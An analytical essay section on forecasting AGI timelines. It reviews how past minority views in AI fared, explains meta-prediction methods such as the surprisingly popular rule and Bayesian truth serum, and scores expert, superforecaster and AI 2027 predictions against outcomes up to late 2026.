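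The believers in scaling were right that larger models would gain broad abilities. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews admits to having thought that staking a career on AI was a bad bet. But whether scaling will lead to AGI is a separate question that is still open.

### How the minorities did

| Minority | Wait until the evidence was clear | Right about direction | Right about timing | Winning method absorbed rival ideas |
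|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron researchers, 1969 | 17 years for multilayer learning | Yes | No, they hoped for much faster results | Little at first |
| Dreyfus, 1965 | Under 10 years for the slowdown, decades for the rest | Partly | Yes about the slowdown, no date for the solution | Yes, learning networks run on digital computers |
| Lighthill, 1973 | Decades | Partly | Yes about general robots | Yes, networks now guide search |
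| Critics of expert systems, 1984 | 3 years | Yes | Yes | Yes, ordinary software kept the rules |
| Statistical speech and translation, 1972 and 1988 | 15 to 20 years each | Yes | No clear dates | Yes, dictionaries and grammar |
| Neural network researchers, 1989 | 23 years | Yes | No, the hopes of the 1980s were early | Yes, later systems added search |
| Believers in scaling, 2018–2020 | 2 to 5 years | Yes on broad abilities, open on AGI | Mostly | Yes, reinforcement learning and software tools |

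The timing column is the least reliable. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that old long-range forecasts are often too vague to score, and most of these dissenters gave no date. Those who did give dates for AI performed poorly, whichever side they were on. Armstrong and colleagues examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Leaving out dates after 2100, the experts' predictions had a standard deviation of 26 years and the non-experts' 27. More than a third put AI 15 to 25 years in the future, whenever the forecaster was writing. (Muehlhauser warns that about 70% of the individual forecasts in a related collection came from three groups of people, so this pattern may partly reflect who was easy to find.)

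Forecasters are also poor judges of their own success. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil, a famous optimist, published a book that included predictions for 2009. Nine volunteers checked 172 of these and rated 42% true or weakly true, which Armstrong and colleagues consider impressive for such specific claims. Kurzweil scored himself 102 out of 108 in his own reviews. Someone else should therefore score the predictions of any dissenter, in either camp, who claims to have been right all along.

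The last column helps explain why both sides of an old dispute can claim to have been right. They could do so again if AGI turns out to be a large neural network with some new kind of memory. For a timeline, how long the new part took to find matters more than who deserves credit.

### The bitter lesson as a reading of this history

Optimists about scaling can cite Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argues that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision built human knowledge into their systems, which helped for a while and then held them back. General methods that could use more computation, mainly search and learning, overtook those systems. On this reading, anyone who bets on a clever design is repeating an old mistake.

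The cases of speech, translation and ImageNet fit well. But soon after the essay appeared, the roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that plenty of human ingenuity had gone into the winning systems. For example, the network that won ImageNet applied the same detectors everywhere in an image, because an engineer knew that a cat in the corner is still a cat. Perceptrons were also a general learning method, but a single layer can't compute "exclusive or" at any size, so they needed a way to train more layers, not just more computation.

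So the history supports preferring methods that improve with computation, but it doesn't show that the current method will be enough. Sutton himself now doubts that language models are the right method.

### Why seven wins don't make a success rate

Every minority in the table was at least partly right, so the table is biased towards winners, as are the famous cases from other sciences. Three failures are easy to add. The librarian Mortimer Taube argued in 1961 that a theorem of Kurt Gödel's about the limits of formal systems rules out machine intelligence, and Muehlhauser gave up on Taube's book after four unpersuasive chapters. The philosopher John Lucas used the same theorem that year to argue that no machine could match a mind. Douglas Lenat's Cyc project set out in 1984 to write down common sense by hand, and language models have overtaken it. Adding these three lowers the success rate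 to seven out of ten. Adding every abandoned research program since 1956 might bring it below 5%.

The cases aren't independent either. The perceptron researchers, the neural network researchers of the 1990s and the believers in scaling made much the same bet at different times. Dreyfus, Lighthill and the critics of expert systems attacked the symbolic methods those groups bet against. Arguably the whole table records one event, the victory of learning from data over hand-written rules. Even if we generously count two independent disputes, with minorities winning one and losing the other, a forecaster who began by treating every success rate as equally likely would have a 90% range of 14% to 86% for the true rate.

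The direction of the majority's past errors gives little guidance, because the majority has erred both ways. Dreyfus, Lighthill and the critics of the 1980s were right to expect less progress than the majority did, while the believers in neural networks and scaling were right to expect more. LeCun's part in the 2012 victory of neural networks doesn't settle the scaling dispute either, since Sutskever was on the same side and then helped lead OpenAI's bet on scaling.

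A forecaster also can't rely on credentials or on the size of the minority. Armstrong and colleagues suggest in a footnote that a small minority is most likely a fringe group that is wrong. Yet they also admit that by any reasonable standard the Dartmouth proposal should have been more reliable than Dreyfus, an outsider with almost no allies in the field. Muehlhauser guesses that about 40 hours of study in the 1960s would have led him to views like Shannon's and Pierce's. He may be right, but he made that guess with the benefit of hindsight.

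### Being right and waiting

The minorities who backed an unfashionable method waited about two to 23 years for clear evidence, and much longer for some of the results they had hoped for. A timeline forecast therefore has to estimate this delay as well as how much weight to give the skeptics.

Suppose AGI has an 80% chance of arriving by the end of 2035 if the present approach is enough. If it isn't, suppose AGI arrives once someone finds the missing ingredient and makes it work, which has the same chance of happening in every year from 2027. The table gives the overall probability of AGI by the end of 2035.

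| Median wait for the ingredient | Skeptics get 20% weight | Skeptics get 50% weight |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 78% | 76% |
| 20 years | 69% | 53% |

The weight given to the skeptics hardly matters if the wait is short, but it changes the forecast by 16 points if the wait is long. It is therefore a mistake to spend most of the time estimating the weight and very little estimating the length of the wait.

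The wait for a missing ingredient may be shorter now. Progress on neural networks had to wait for data and fast chips, but both are now abundant, and the field has far more researchers. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish goals that need "grind", which planners can often schedule, from goals that need insight, whose timing nobody can predict. Their example of the second kind was the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unsolved when they wrote in 2014 and which a mathematician working with Claude proved in November 2026. If AI can speed up insight as well as grind, the wait might be short. But a new architecture is harder to judge than a proof, which a program can check. Its first version may look worse than the methods it will replace, as neural networks did in 2000.

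### What starting weight the record can justify

The log score gives a rough way to set a lower limit on the starting weight. A forecaster who gives a minority view a 2% chance of being right scores −3.91 if it is right, compared with −1.61 for one who gives it 20%. If the view is wrong, the scores are −0.02 and −0.22. The forecaster at 20% therefore does better on average if such minorities are right more than about 8% of the time. Given how often the AI majority has misjudged its own methods, it seems very likely that they are, even after a large allowance for minorities that were wrong and have been forgotten.

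Raising the starting weight from 20% to 50% makes forecasts more accurate only if such minorities are right more than about a third of the time. The record of past AI disputes can't show whether they are, and it is consistent with any starting weight from about 10% to 50% for the claim that the present approach lacks something essential. A forecaster who went above 50% would be treating a list of famous minorities who turned out to be right as a fair sample. Within the range, the forecaster has to choose based on what today's skeptics know and how accurate their own predictions have been.

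## Finding informed dissent before the answer is known

The skeptics' starting weight depends partly on how much they know, but nobody has a track record on whether the present approach will reach AGI. A forecaster can still ask experts whether it will, and also ask them to predict how other experts will answer, which is called a meta-prediction. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, showed that comparing meta-predictions with actual answers can sometimes reveal that a minority is right, even with a single question and no record of anyone's past accuracy.

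### The surprisingly popular rule

The capital of Pennsylvania is Harrisburg, but most people think it is Philadelphia, because Philadelphia is large and famous. Suppose people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital, and also to predict how others will answer. Those who answer "yes" expect nearly everyone to agree, and most who answer "no" also predict many "yes" votes, because they realize that others will get it wrong. The average prediction for "yes" is therefore very high, and the actual vote falls short of it. The rule is to choose the answer that gets more votes than people predicted, which in this case is "no".

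A simple model shows why this isn't luck. Imagine two possible worlds. In one, Philadelphia is the capital and 90% of people would vote "yes". In the other it isn't, and only 60% would, because some people have heard of Harrisburg. "Yes" wins in both, so the majority vote can't tell us which world we are in. Suppose that respondents know the two percentages but not which world is real. Someone who gives a probability p to Philadelphia being the capital should then predict a "yes" vote of

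$$0.9\,p + 0.6\,(1-p) = 0.6 + 0.3\,p$$

Anyone who isn't certain that the answer is "no" predicts a "yes" vote above 60%. The actual "yes" vote is 60%, so people overestimate it on average, and "no" is surprisingly popular. If Philadelphia were the capital, the "yes" vote would be 90%, people would underestimate it, and the rule would give "yes".

Suppose the two worlds seem equally likely at first. By Bayes' rule, people whose evidence points to "yes" should then be 60% sure of it and predict a 78% "yes" vote. People whose evidence points to "no" should give "yes" a 20% chance and predict a 66% "yes" vote. The average prediction is 73% in the world where 60% vote "yes" and 77% in the world where 90% do, a difference of only about 4 points when the votes differ by 30.

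The argument depends on an answer getting more votes when it is true than when it is false. Prelec and colleagues derive this from Bayes' rule, which for "yes" gives

$$\frac{P(\text{vote yes}\mid\text{yes is true})}{P(\text{vote yes}\mid\text{yes is false})} = \frac{\text{odds of yes, given a yes vote}}{\text{odds of yes beforehand}}$$

People who vote "yes" give it a higher probability than people who vote "no" do, and its prior probability is an average over both groups, so the ratio on the right is above one.

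Giving more weight to confident voters can't work in general. Prelec and colleagues modeled the Philadelphia question and one about Columbia, which really is the capital of South Carolina. In both models, two thirds of people vote "yes" with 67% confidence and one third vote "no" with 83% confidence, yet the correct answer is "no" for Philadelphia and "yes" for Columbia. The voters' responses differ only in their predictions of how others will vote. The average predicted "yes" vote is 81% for Philadelphia and 42% for Columbia, so the actual 67% is surprisingly low for the first and surprisingly high for the second.

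### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that respondents share the same background knowledge and know how people would vote in each possible world. Each person's other evidence must be independent of everyone else's once the true answer is fixed, so twenty people who all rely on one blog post break the assumption. The proof also requires many respondents who vote for what they believe.

*A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) explains that meta-predictions, or people's predictions of others' answers, are a way to get at knowledge of how people would vote in a world that doesn't exist. It cites psychological research in which people treated their own answer as an "informative sample of one" when guessing what others thought, which is roughly how the model's respondents behave.

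The rule still works if people consider only the world they think more likely when they predict others' answers. But if they have no idea what others think and all predict 50%, it returns the majority's answer, a weakness the economist Aurelien Baillon pointed out in an MIT news report. Even with ideal respondents, the surprisingly popular answer will be wrong if their evidence is misleading.

### Tests on questions with known answers

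Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items. Three groups judged 50 statements about state capitals, another group answered 80 trivia questions, 25 dermatologists judged whether 80 skin lesions were malignant, and both art professionals and students priced 90 artworks. The rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote. On the 290 items for which the researchers had measured confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a confidence-weighted vote.

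The benefit varied widely. On state capitals, the rule cut errors by 48%. But every statement in that test claimed that a state's most populous city is its capital. That claim is usually false but tempting, so people kept making the kind of mistake the rule is designed to correct. On trivia, the rule cut errors by only 14%. For 81% of those questions, the average predicted vote was between 40% and 60%, which left the rule few chances to overturn a majority.

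The artworks are a better guide to disputes among experts. Most modern art sells for little, so an expert who doesn't recognize a piece will sensibly guess that it is cheap. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of correctly judging it to be worth more than $30,000, but the majority vote was right only 10% of the time. The professionals all relied on the same fact about prices, so adding up their votes counted that fact many times. The surprisingly popular rule lowered the share of votes needed for an "expensive" verdict from 50% to about 25%.

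Something similar could happen with AGI. Most experts know that bold forecasts about AI have often been too early, and most have seen the charts of rising time horizons. In Scientific American's *Hive Mind*, Prelec contrasts evidence that is widely known with evidence "concentrated in small groups". A forecaster would like to know which camp has more of the concentrated evidence.

### Paying for honest answers

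Experts may have reasons not to give their real opinion in a survey, such as an employer's share price or a grant. They could also rig the surprisingly popular rule by submitting a very low prediction for the answer they want to win. Prelec had already published a payment rule in 2004, the Bayesian truth serum, that discourages both. A respondent who gives answer k receives the score

$$\ln\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k} + \sum_j \bar{x}_j \ln\frac{y_j}{\bar{x}_j}$$

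where x̄ is the share of people who gave an answer, ȳ is the average share that people predicted for it (a geometric average), and y is the respondent's own prediction. The first term is positive if the respondent's answer is more common than people predicted. The second is a penalty for predicting the vote badly, and is zero for a perfect prediction.

In the Philadelphia model, answering "yes" scores −0.20 on the first term and answering "no" scores 0.42. But someone who believes "yes" doesn't know that these scores apply. They think there is a 60% chance that "yes" is true, in which case "yes" scores 0.16 and "no" scores −0.83. On average they expect 0.02 for an honest "yes" and −0.33 for a dishonest "no". Someone who believes "no" expects 0.17 for saying so and −0.12 for pretending otherwise. Each side expects to score highest by being honest, provided the others are honest too.

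Organizers can calculate these payments without ever learning the true answer, which is a big advantage for questions about AGI because they could pay people next week instead of in 2050. But the money rewards honesty, not accuracy, so a sincere but wrong answer earns a lot if it turns out to be more common than expected. Few respondents will work through the formula, so most would have to trust that honest answers earn them more.

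### From votes to dates and probabilities

A timeline survey needs dates and probabilities, and the surprisingly popular rule produces only a "yes" or "no". Later methods use meta-predictions to adjust numerical estimates. In *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* (2019), Asa Palley and Jack Soll start from the same problem of evidence that a crowd counts too often. Suppose everyone has seen shared evidence that suggests a value s, and person i also has private evidence that suggests tᵢ. If each person gives their private evidence a weight of w, their estimate is

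$$x_i = (1-w)\,s + w\,t_i$$

Now ask the same person to predict the average of everyone else's estimates. They know the shared evidence, and their best guess about other people's private evidence is their own estimate of the truth, so their prediction is

$$z_i = (1-w)\,s + w\,x_i$$

Let x̄, z̄ and t̄ be the crowd's averages. Subtracting one equation from the other gives x̄ − z̄ = w(t̄ − x̄). The gap between what people estimate and what they expect others to estimate therefore points towards the private evidence, and Palley and Soll's simplest correction moves the average by that gap:

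$$\bar{x} + (\bar{x} - \bar{z})$$

Suppose public benchmark charts suggest AGI in 2032, experts' private evidence suggests 2040 on average, and each expert weights the two equally. Their average estimate is 2036, and their average prediction of others' estimates is 2034. Adding the two-year difference to their average estimate gives a corrected estimate of 2038. If the crowd is large and the private evidence is independent, the ideal estimate would be close to 2040, so the correction covers about half the distance from 2036.

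This version treats all experts as equally well informed. Palley and Ville Satopää later proposed weighting people instead, so that their combined prediction of the crowd's average estimate is as accurate as possible. *Hidden Experts in the Crowd* (Wilkening, Martinie and Howe, 2022) adapted the surprisingly popular rule to probabilities, to give more influence to people with better private evidence. In *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*, Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020) weighted each forecast by how far it was from the forecaster's own prediction of what others would say. An extremized version, which pushes the combined probability further from 50%, beat all the other methods they tested.

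I would be wary of applying that last method to AGI, but the reason is easiest to see with numbers.

In the earlier example, 80 optimists give AGI by 2035 a probability of 60% and 20 skeptics give it 10%. Suppose the optimists expect the group's average forecast to be 55% and the skeptics expect it to be 50%. Each optimist gets a weight of 5 and each skeptic a weight of 40, so the combined forecast falls from 50% to 27%. The skeptics have two thirds of the total weight, mainly because they know their view is unusual. Someone who disagrees with everybody out of habit knows that too, and the calculation doesn't distinguish that person from a specialist who has run a revealing experiment.

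Checking how well experts predict each other's forecasts could help a little. Schroeder (2025) and co-authors propose that people who do this accurately are also likely to be more accurate about the question itself. A forecaster can score these predictions as soon as the survey closes. But the scores measure knowledge of the field's opinions, and a well-connected expert could score well without knowing much about neural networks.

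### Questions about the future

The surprisingly popular rule has helped only slightly in predicting future events. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, collected predictions of American football games, the 2018 US elections and basketball games. The table shows how many outcomes each method got right, with half a point for a tie. The football and election figures are for people who did well on a knowledge test. The basketball figures are for all participants, most of whom were recruited from online forums for fans and gamblers. FiveThirtyEight was a website that made statistical forecasts.

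| Events | Majority | Surprisingly popular | FiveThirtyEight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 216 football games | 127.5 | 130 | 134 |
| 110 election races | 87.5 | 91 | 95 |
| 465 basketball games | 306.5 | 313 | 317 |

Across the three studies, the rule got 12.5 more outcomes right than the majority out of 791, or about 5% fewer errors. A difference that small could easily be luck. The advantage also depended on which participants were counted. With all the football participants included, the rule did worse than the majority (51.4% right against 53.9%). Among people who merely rated themselves extremely knowledgeable about politics, the rule got 71.8% of the election races right and the majority got 77.3%.

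Lee, Danileiko and Vi (2018), in *Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games*, had earlier reported that, among self-rated experts, the rule got 174 of a season's 256 football games right, compared with 172.5 for the majority. After Martinie alerted them to a coding error, their *Corrigendum* lowered the rule's total to 170, slightly below the majority's. In one of their examples, a game between Cleveland and Pittsburgh, 22% of the experts chose Cleveland and the average prediction was that 20% would, so the rule's answer was Cleveland. Pittsburgh won. No week had more than 33 experts, so a gap of less than one person's vote was enough to overturn the majority.

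These results are probably weak because nobody knows in advance who will win on Sunday, whereas some people do know the capital of Pennsylvania. The rule can bring out private evidence about a future event, but there may be little of it. The scaling dispute falls between these cases. Whether today's networks lack something essential is partly a question about existing methods, and some researchers have seen relevant unpublished experiments. When AGI arrives also depends on investment, politics and future discoveries. Meta-predictions are therefore more promising for judging whether today's networks lack something essential than for predicting when AGI will arrive.

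### What language researchers thought about scaling in 2022

In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues polled researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds software for working with human language. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2023) analyses answers from 327 people who had recently published at least two papers at the field's main venues, about 5% of those eligible. Respondents said whether they agreed with a series of statements, including on scaling, and predicted what percentage of the eligible researchers would agree with each.

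Respondents considered the strong claim that scaling up established techniques with the computation and data that could exist this century would be enough to solve practically any important real-world problem in NLP. Only 17% agreed, while the average prediction was 47%, the largest error in the survey. "Disagree" was therefore both the majority answer, at 83%, and surprisingly popular, since respondents had expected only 53%. The rule supports the skeptics, who were not a minority in this group.

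Some of the other statements are also worth a look, because four years of evidence have accumulated since.

| Statement | Agreed | Predicted | Rule's answer | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled-up existing techniques can solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% | No | Disputed |
| Explicit representations of linguistic structure will be necessary for some important problems | 50% | 38% | Yes | Mostly against |
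| NLP funding and jobs will fall by at least half within ten years | 30% | 38% | No | In favor so far |
| Recent large-scale models are significant steps towards AGI | 57% | 57% | None | Strongly suggests yes |

The rule probably fails on the second statement. Today's leading models translate, summarize and hold conversations without any hand-built representation of grammar or meaning, although someone could still find an important problem that needs one. On the fourth statement, the closest to AGI timelines, respondents predicted the vote almost perfectly, so the rule gives no answer.

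### Did the assumptions hold?

The 30-point gap on scaling is too large for the model behind the rule. Suppose that people who agreed with the statement gave it an 80% chance on average, and people who disagreed gave it 20%. The overall average is then about 30%. Suppose also that 60% of researchers would have agreed in a world where the statement was true. By the same reasoning as for Philadelphia, the average prediction should have been

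$$17\% + 0.30 \times (60\% - 17\%) \approx 30\%$$

Respondents predicted 47%. The model gives only 42%, even if every researcher would have agreed in that world. Its probabilities are invented, but they would have to be quite strange to produce 47%, so something other than private evidence was probably raising the predictions.

Guessing is one possible explanation. Michael and colleagues mention that unsure respondents may drift towards 50%, and the predicted 47% is very close to that. If everyone had guessed 50%, the rule would have returned the majority's answer, as it did. But guessing can't fully explain the result. On the linguistic structure question, the true share was 50% and respondents predicted 38%, so they erred away from 50%. They seem to have believed that their field was more devoted to scaling than it was.

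The prominence of scaling's advocates could explain this. They were highly visible on social media, and more than three quarters of the respondents used Twitter for news of the field. Google had also announced PaLM, a very large language model, a month before the survey opened. If a few loud people lead everyone to overestimate how common a view is, that view will be surprisingly unpopular whether it is true or false. The same would happen to the skeptics' view if LeCun and Marcus got most of the attention.

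Another problem is that respondents made predictions about all eligible authors, but 73% of those who answered were academics. If researchers in companies were keener on scaling and less likely to take part, respondents overestimated support for scaling by less than the results suggest.

So the result is weak evidence for the skeptics. It could have come from their knowledge, guesswork, publicity or the sample, and we can't separate these causes using the averages.

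### What later progress says about the statement

AI has become far better at language since 2022 than most researchers expected, but this doesn't prove the 17% right, because the statement was about techniques established at the time. Michael and colleagues noted in 2023 that the best models also used newer techniques, and developers have since added large-scale reinforcement learning and reasoning at the time of use. Skeptics can say these were the missing techniques, though believers can reply that reinforcement learning was decades old by 2022 and that developers mainly scaled it up. Settling this would require running the methods of 2022 with all the computation this century will offer, which nobody has done.

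Someone who had used the rule in 2022 to forecast AI progress could therefore have been right about the statement but badly wrong about the pace. The vote is also not direct evidence about AGI, since a system could solve every important language problem and be unable to run a laboratory. The 83% were not voting on the present approach, which includes the newer techniques.

### Adding meta-predictions to a timeline survey

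The extra questions take only a few minutes. A survey of AI experts could include the following:

1. Given the evidence available today, is it more likely than not that the present approach will reach AGI? (The definitions of both terms go next to the question.)
2. What probability would you give it?
3. What percentage of the other respondents will answer "yes" to the first question, and what will their average probability be?
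4. What is the main evidence for your answer, and do you think most other respondents know about it?

The phrase "given the evidence available today" follows a suggestion by Prelec and colleagues, and makes clear that respondents are judging the evidence, not claiming to know the future. For dates, organizers can repeat the first three questions for AGI by 2030, 2035 and 2045. This is easier than offering a list of date ranges. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) explains that when a question has several options, each respondent has to predict the share of people who will choose each one.

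Respondents should give exact percentages and have a "no idea" option. Michael and colleagues offered five ranges and counted each as its midpoint, so the lowest possible average prediction was 10%, and an answer with less than 10% support could not have been surprisingly popular. Organizers should also tell respondents who is taking part, and collect all the answers before anyone discusses them. A short test of knowledge about recent AI research would help identify the experts, since self-ratings worked badly for the elections. Confidence is also a poor guide to the accuracy of meta-predictions. In the longer 2022 version of Michael and colleagues' paper, people who were completely confident in their meta-predictions had the largest average error, 20.9 points.

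The survey would also benefit from an opinion question whose true split the organizers know but haven't published. If respondents overestimate support for scaling on that question by 15 points, they probably do so on the main question too.

### When not to trust the answer

A small gap means little, because with 100 respondents and a 20% minority, chance alone can easily move the observed share by eight points in either direction. A large gap is also unreliable if many predictions are near 50% or if one camp has dominated the news.

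Answers that are widely known to be rare cause a different problem. Suppose everyone predicts that 1% of people will say the Earth is flat, but 4% tick that box as a joke or by mistake. The flat-Earth answer is then surprisingly popular. A fringe theory of AGI could win the same way, so organizers should read its supporters' reasons before taking the result seriously.

Publicity can also ruin the method. Now that many AI researchers have seen AAAI's figure of 76%, they may repeat it when asked what their colleagues think about scaling. The gap between predictions and answers would then reflect differences between the two surveys rather than private knowledge.

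Even a clear result should change the skeptics' weight only modestly, because the rule has done little to improve forecasts of real events. Suppose a forecaster initially gives the skeptics a 30% weight and thinks a surprisingly popular "no" has a 60% chance of occurring if they are right and a 40% chance if they are wrong. Seeing that result multiplies the odds by 1.5 and raises the weight to 39%. If the skeptics' written answers also cite experiments that few optimists had heard of, those experiments are a better reason than the vote to raise the weight further.

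## Scoring both camps on forecasts that have come due

A forecaster can also check how each side's predictions have turned out. As of December 2026, dozens of forecasting questions about AI have resolved, but hardly any of the people who answered them were asked whether today's networks lack an essential ingredient. The exercises mostly compare superforecasters with AI researchers, or people who expect AGI early with people who expect it late. They therefore test beliefs about the pace of progress, and are relevant to the scaling dispute only where optimists and skeptics made different predictions.

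### Two early contests

In mid-2021 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt organised a contest in which superforecasters at the company Hypermind predicted scores on two benchmarks a year ahead. MATH contains competition problems for strong high school students, and MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. Planned Obsolescence reports that the best MATH score was about 7% when the benchmark came out. The superforecasters predicted about 13% for June 2022, and the result was 50%. They expected the MMLU score to rise from 44% to 57%, and it reached 68%. Steinhardt had expected even less progress on MATH than the superforecasters did.

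"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" made something close to a skeptic's claim. It said that accuracy was rising very slowly with model size, and that on this trend substantial progress would take better algorithms as well as scale. Minerva, the model that reached 50%, was a very large Google language model with extra training on mathematical text. It wrote out its working, and Google took the most common of many answers to each problem. An optimist would call this scaling plus a few tricks, but a skeptic could reply that the tricks were the better algorithms the paper had called for. The paper was wrong about the pace, but Minerva's result doesn't settle whether progress needed better algorithms as well as scale.

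Steinhardt adjusted quickly. He published new forecasts for July 2023, and the results fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his predicted ranges, where the 50th would match his median forecast exactly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that superforecasters were still underestimating progress in the second year.

The broader Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts, and 38 of its 172 questions have resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred. QuALITY is a test made up of questions about long texts.

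| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average log score | −2.60 | −1.55 |

Both groups did badly, but the gap of about one point in the log score means experts typically gave the actual outcomes nearly three times as much probability as the other group did.

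Giving specialists more trust when they expected fast progress in their own field would have made forecasts about climate technology less accurate. Domain experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but the price was $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple algorithm that extended the current trend.

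Part of the error on AI may have come from misjudging how much developers would spend on training. Planned Obsolescence notes that both groups expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost about $100–180 million. Within a year, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. A forecaster can make this mistake and still be right about what neural networks can learn.

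### The 2025 survey

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of the year, and 421 took part. The table compares their median forecasts with the outcomes, as reported by Epoch AI. OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model, while the survey was open, and the figures in brackets are the scores after that announcement.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
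|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, research tasks (1 = human expert) | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software fixes | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, security competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
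| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, and the respondents judged their own uncertainty about them well. Some gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. About 81% of those ranges contained it across the five benchmarks, but only 58% did for revenue.

The survey organisers gave respondents an outdated starting figure for revenue, but this explains only part of the error. If respondents had started from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion and assumed that revenue would triple in a year, the fastest growth many of them had in mind, their forecast would still have been only $19 billion.

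Respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. It did so for cybersecurity (forecast at 60%), for chemical, biological and nuclear risks (30%) and for autonomy (65%). The average log score is −0.72, slightly worse than answering 50% to all three.

These forecasters were far from a representative sample of AI experts. AI Digest found most of them through social media and its newsletter. Half expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. So a group that was unusually bullish about AI progress was about right on benchmarks and greatly underestimated revenue.

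### The expert panel's benchmark forecasts

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's forecasts have been further off. When its members forecast FrontierMath scores in 2025, the best system solved 19% of the problems. Murphy and colleagues found that only 23% of experts expected AI to reach 90% on the benchmark's first three tiers by the end of 2030. AI reached 94% in September 2026, according to Todd, whose October review is the fullest attempt so far to score recent forecasts. A June 2026 update corrected errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, so scores from before and after it aren't strictly comparable. But most experts had expected AI to still be below 90% four years later.

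Todd's diagnosis of his own errors probably applies to many of the experts. He had been adding percentage points when he should have been multiplying, since a rise from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. The natural scale is log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. On that scale, the two steps are 0.71 and 0.81, while a rise from 10% to 12% is only 0.20. FrontierMath rose from 2% to 40.7% during 2025, or 3.5 units of log-odds. Another nine months at that pace would have brought the score to about 90%. It is easy to find a curve that fits afterwards, but this one assumes a constant pace.

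The panel's forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, failed almost at once. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Shortly after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%, as the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged. One reader of its report pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five. With such a small sample, its true success rate could be anywhere between about 12% and 62%. Todd gives a higher figure than the institute, 53% for the end of 2025, but the forecast for 2026 was too low on either figure.

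Progress on METR's time horizons was also faster than the panel expected. In April and May 2026, the median expert predicted that the longest horizon at 80% reliability would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR published a figure of three hours and six minutes on May 8, before the survey closed. Todd dates this milestone to April and says it had already met the forecast, but it was slightly below both medians. He also claims more broadly that superforecasters have underestimated AI the most. This fits the contests of 2021 and 2022 well, but in 2026 superforecasters expected an eight-hour horizon at 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did.

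### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is the best-known scenario on the optimists' side. In it, AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July they raised the preliminary figure to about 75%. Todd, who cites a separate update from the project, gives 70–90%.

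The number depends on the averaging method. They preferred to average within categories first, which gives 58–66%. Treating every prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The scenario forecast a score of 85% on SWE-Bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. It slightly underestimated OpenAI's 2025 revenue ($18 billion against about $20 billion) and was much too low on later revenue. Todd notes that it had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Time horizons grew at the pace predicted by the model behind the scenario, but at only two thirds of the pace shown in a graph that the project had published with an error.

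Lifland and Kokotajlo are grading a scenario they helped write, and self-grading went badly in Kurzweil's case. However, they published every prediction and result in a spreadsheet, and their preferred figure is less flattering than the alternatives. *AI 2027* has predicted benchmark results more accurately than the expert panel did. Its most important predictions, about automated research and superintelligence, aren't due until 2027.

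### Mathematics

The largest miss in the record concerns mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences. According to Todd, their median estimate was that AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI published a solution to one of the prize problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026, about 28 years before the median estimate.

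They had also become slightly more pessimistic. VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reported that the 2023 survey's estimate for the same kind of problem was 27 years, or 2050. Different people answered each time, so the change may be due to chance.

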